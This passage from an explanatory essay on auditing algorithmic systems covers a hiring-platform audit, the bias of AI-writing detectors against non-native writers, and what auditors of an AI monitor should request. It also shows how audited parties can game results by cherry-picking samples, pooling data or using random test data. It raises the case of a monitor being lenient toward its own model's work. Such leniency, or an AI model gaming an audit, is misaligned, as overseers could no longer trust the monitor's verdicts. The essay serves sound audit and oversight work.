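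These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat every pairing as independent even though the same person can appear in many. This matters most for the small groups. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of 285 non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, a shortfall of about 4.4 standard deviations. If the 285 are pairings rather than people, a design effect of 5 would reduce the shortfall to just under two standard deviations and raise the p-value to about 0.05. Galdón-Clavell describes the result as indicative, which seems right.

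Some of the denominators are also unclear. The audit reports that the group from outside the European Union had 242 people and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. One person in 242 would be 0.41%, so the percentage must have a different denominator. The audit also reports that 24% of the records lack a gender, which would leave about 378,000 of the 497,000 pairings, yet it counts more than 240,000 each for men and women, or more than 480,000 in total.

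The audit could not establish where the gaps came from. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, or which candidates the searches left out. The platform's owner did not disclose how the platform ranks candidates. The data did not include qualifications or work experience, so women and men with the same salary band may still have differed in ways that an employer could legitimately consider. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Either a search filter or whoever prepared the data could have excluded them.

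### Essays that people are known to have written

An auditor who supplies the test items doesn't need the system owner's records. This works well for AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, because any flag on an essay known to be written by a person is a false positive.

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) gave seven detectors 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

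A gap of that size is far beyond chance, even if we count essays rather than the seven verdicts on each. But the two sets differed in more than their writers' first language, including age and topic. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the wording of the same essays. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, the false-flag rate fell to about 12%. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to more than half. The detectors were apparently reacting to plain, predictable wording, which is more common among people writing in a second language. (They were also more willing to accept an essay after an AI system had edited it.)

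Later work shows that the bias is not inevitable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Their detectors were almost always right, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. This does not show that commercial detectors are unbiased, because judging essays from one exam is easier than judging any text a student might submit.

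Testing a more accurate detector takes a much larger sample. If it wrongly flags 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native speakers, an auditor needs about 2,300 essays from each group for 80% power. With 91 essays by non-native speakers and 88 by native speakers, the auditor would expect about two false flags in the first group and one in the second. A school that tests a detector on a hundred essays can find a bias as large as the one in 2023, but it can't reliably detect a doubled risk of a false accusation.

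### What an auditor should ask for

These cases suggest that a developer whose monitor is being audited should first give the auditor the number of items reviewed for each author, not just the number flagged. In the example of 40 flags against 60, if the monitor's own model had written only 250 of the 1,000 changes, the false-flag rates would be 16% for its own model and 8% for the other changes, and the monitor would look harsh on its own model instead of lenient.

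The auditor also needs the rules that decided which items entered the record. A filter may have approved some items before they reached the monitor, and someone may have deleted failed runs or test sessions. The record should state the monitor's version, instructions and flagging threshold, and when each changed. The threshold is easy to overlook. New York's auditors compare the share of each group's applicants who score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth, where the groups can differ much more.

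Each verdict should have identifiers for the item, the task and the run, so that the auditor can find repeated reviews and calculate a design effect, match two versions of one item, and check the order of the flags. The auditor can also use them to detect copied data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that different employers had published for the same tools, and often couldn't tell whether the employers had pooled their data or reused one analysis. Coded identifiers work for all of this without revealing who wrote each item. Where the groups are people, a third party can hold the key and return totals, much as the Dutch statistics office did.

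Finally, both sides should agree on the test before anyone sees the counts. Their written plan should name the groups, the outcome counted, the test and its threshold, the largest tolerable bias, how many times the data will be analyzed, and how missing items will be handled. Otherwise, either side can choose whichever defensible method favors it. For example, the 40–60 split is significant by Fisher's test but not by the binomial test.

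### When the audited party chooses the data

A fixed test gives little protection if the developer can choose the data it is run on. Suppose a hiring tool selects half of all men and 37.5% of women, a true ratio of 0.75. An audit of 200 men and 200 women will show a ratio of 0.8 or more, and so pass, about 29% of the time. If the vendor can draw five separate samples and submit the best, its chance of passing rises to about 82%, without any false figures in the audit. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with trying analyses until one is significant.

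Pooling can have the same effect without repeated attempts. New York allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose nine of ten equally sized employers select half of their men and half of their women, while the tenth selects half of its men but a quarter of its women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95. The tenth employer can publish 0.95 as its audit result, although its own ratio is 0.5.

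New York also allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read used scores from a random-number generator, and others used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores do not depend on sex or race, so an audit of them would find no bias in any tool. One auditor said its clients had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Some companies replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so outsiders could not compare the two.

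For an AI monitor, the auditor should draw the sample at random from the complete log. The auditor can check the log's completeness against a record the monitoring team does not control, such as the list of changes in the code repository or the bills for running the monitor. If the developer will not release the log, the auditor can plant items in the monitor's normal work without revealing which ones they are. The developer then cannot leave out inconvenient verdicts, because the auditor knows how many there should be.
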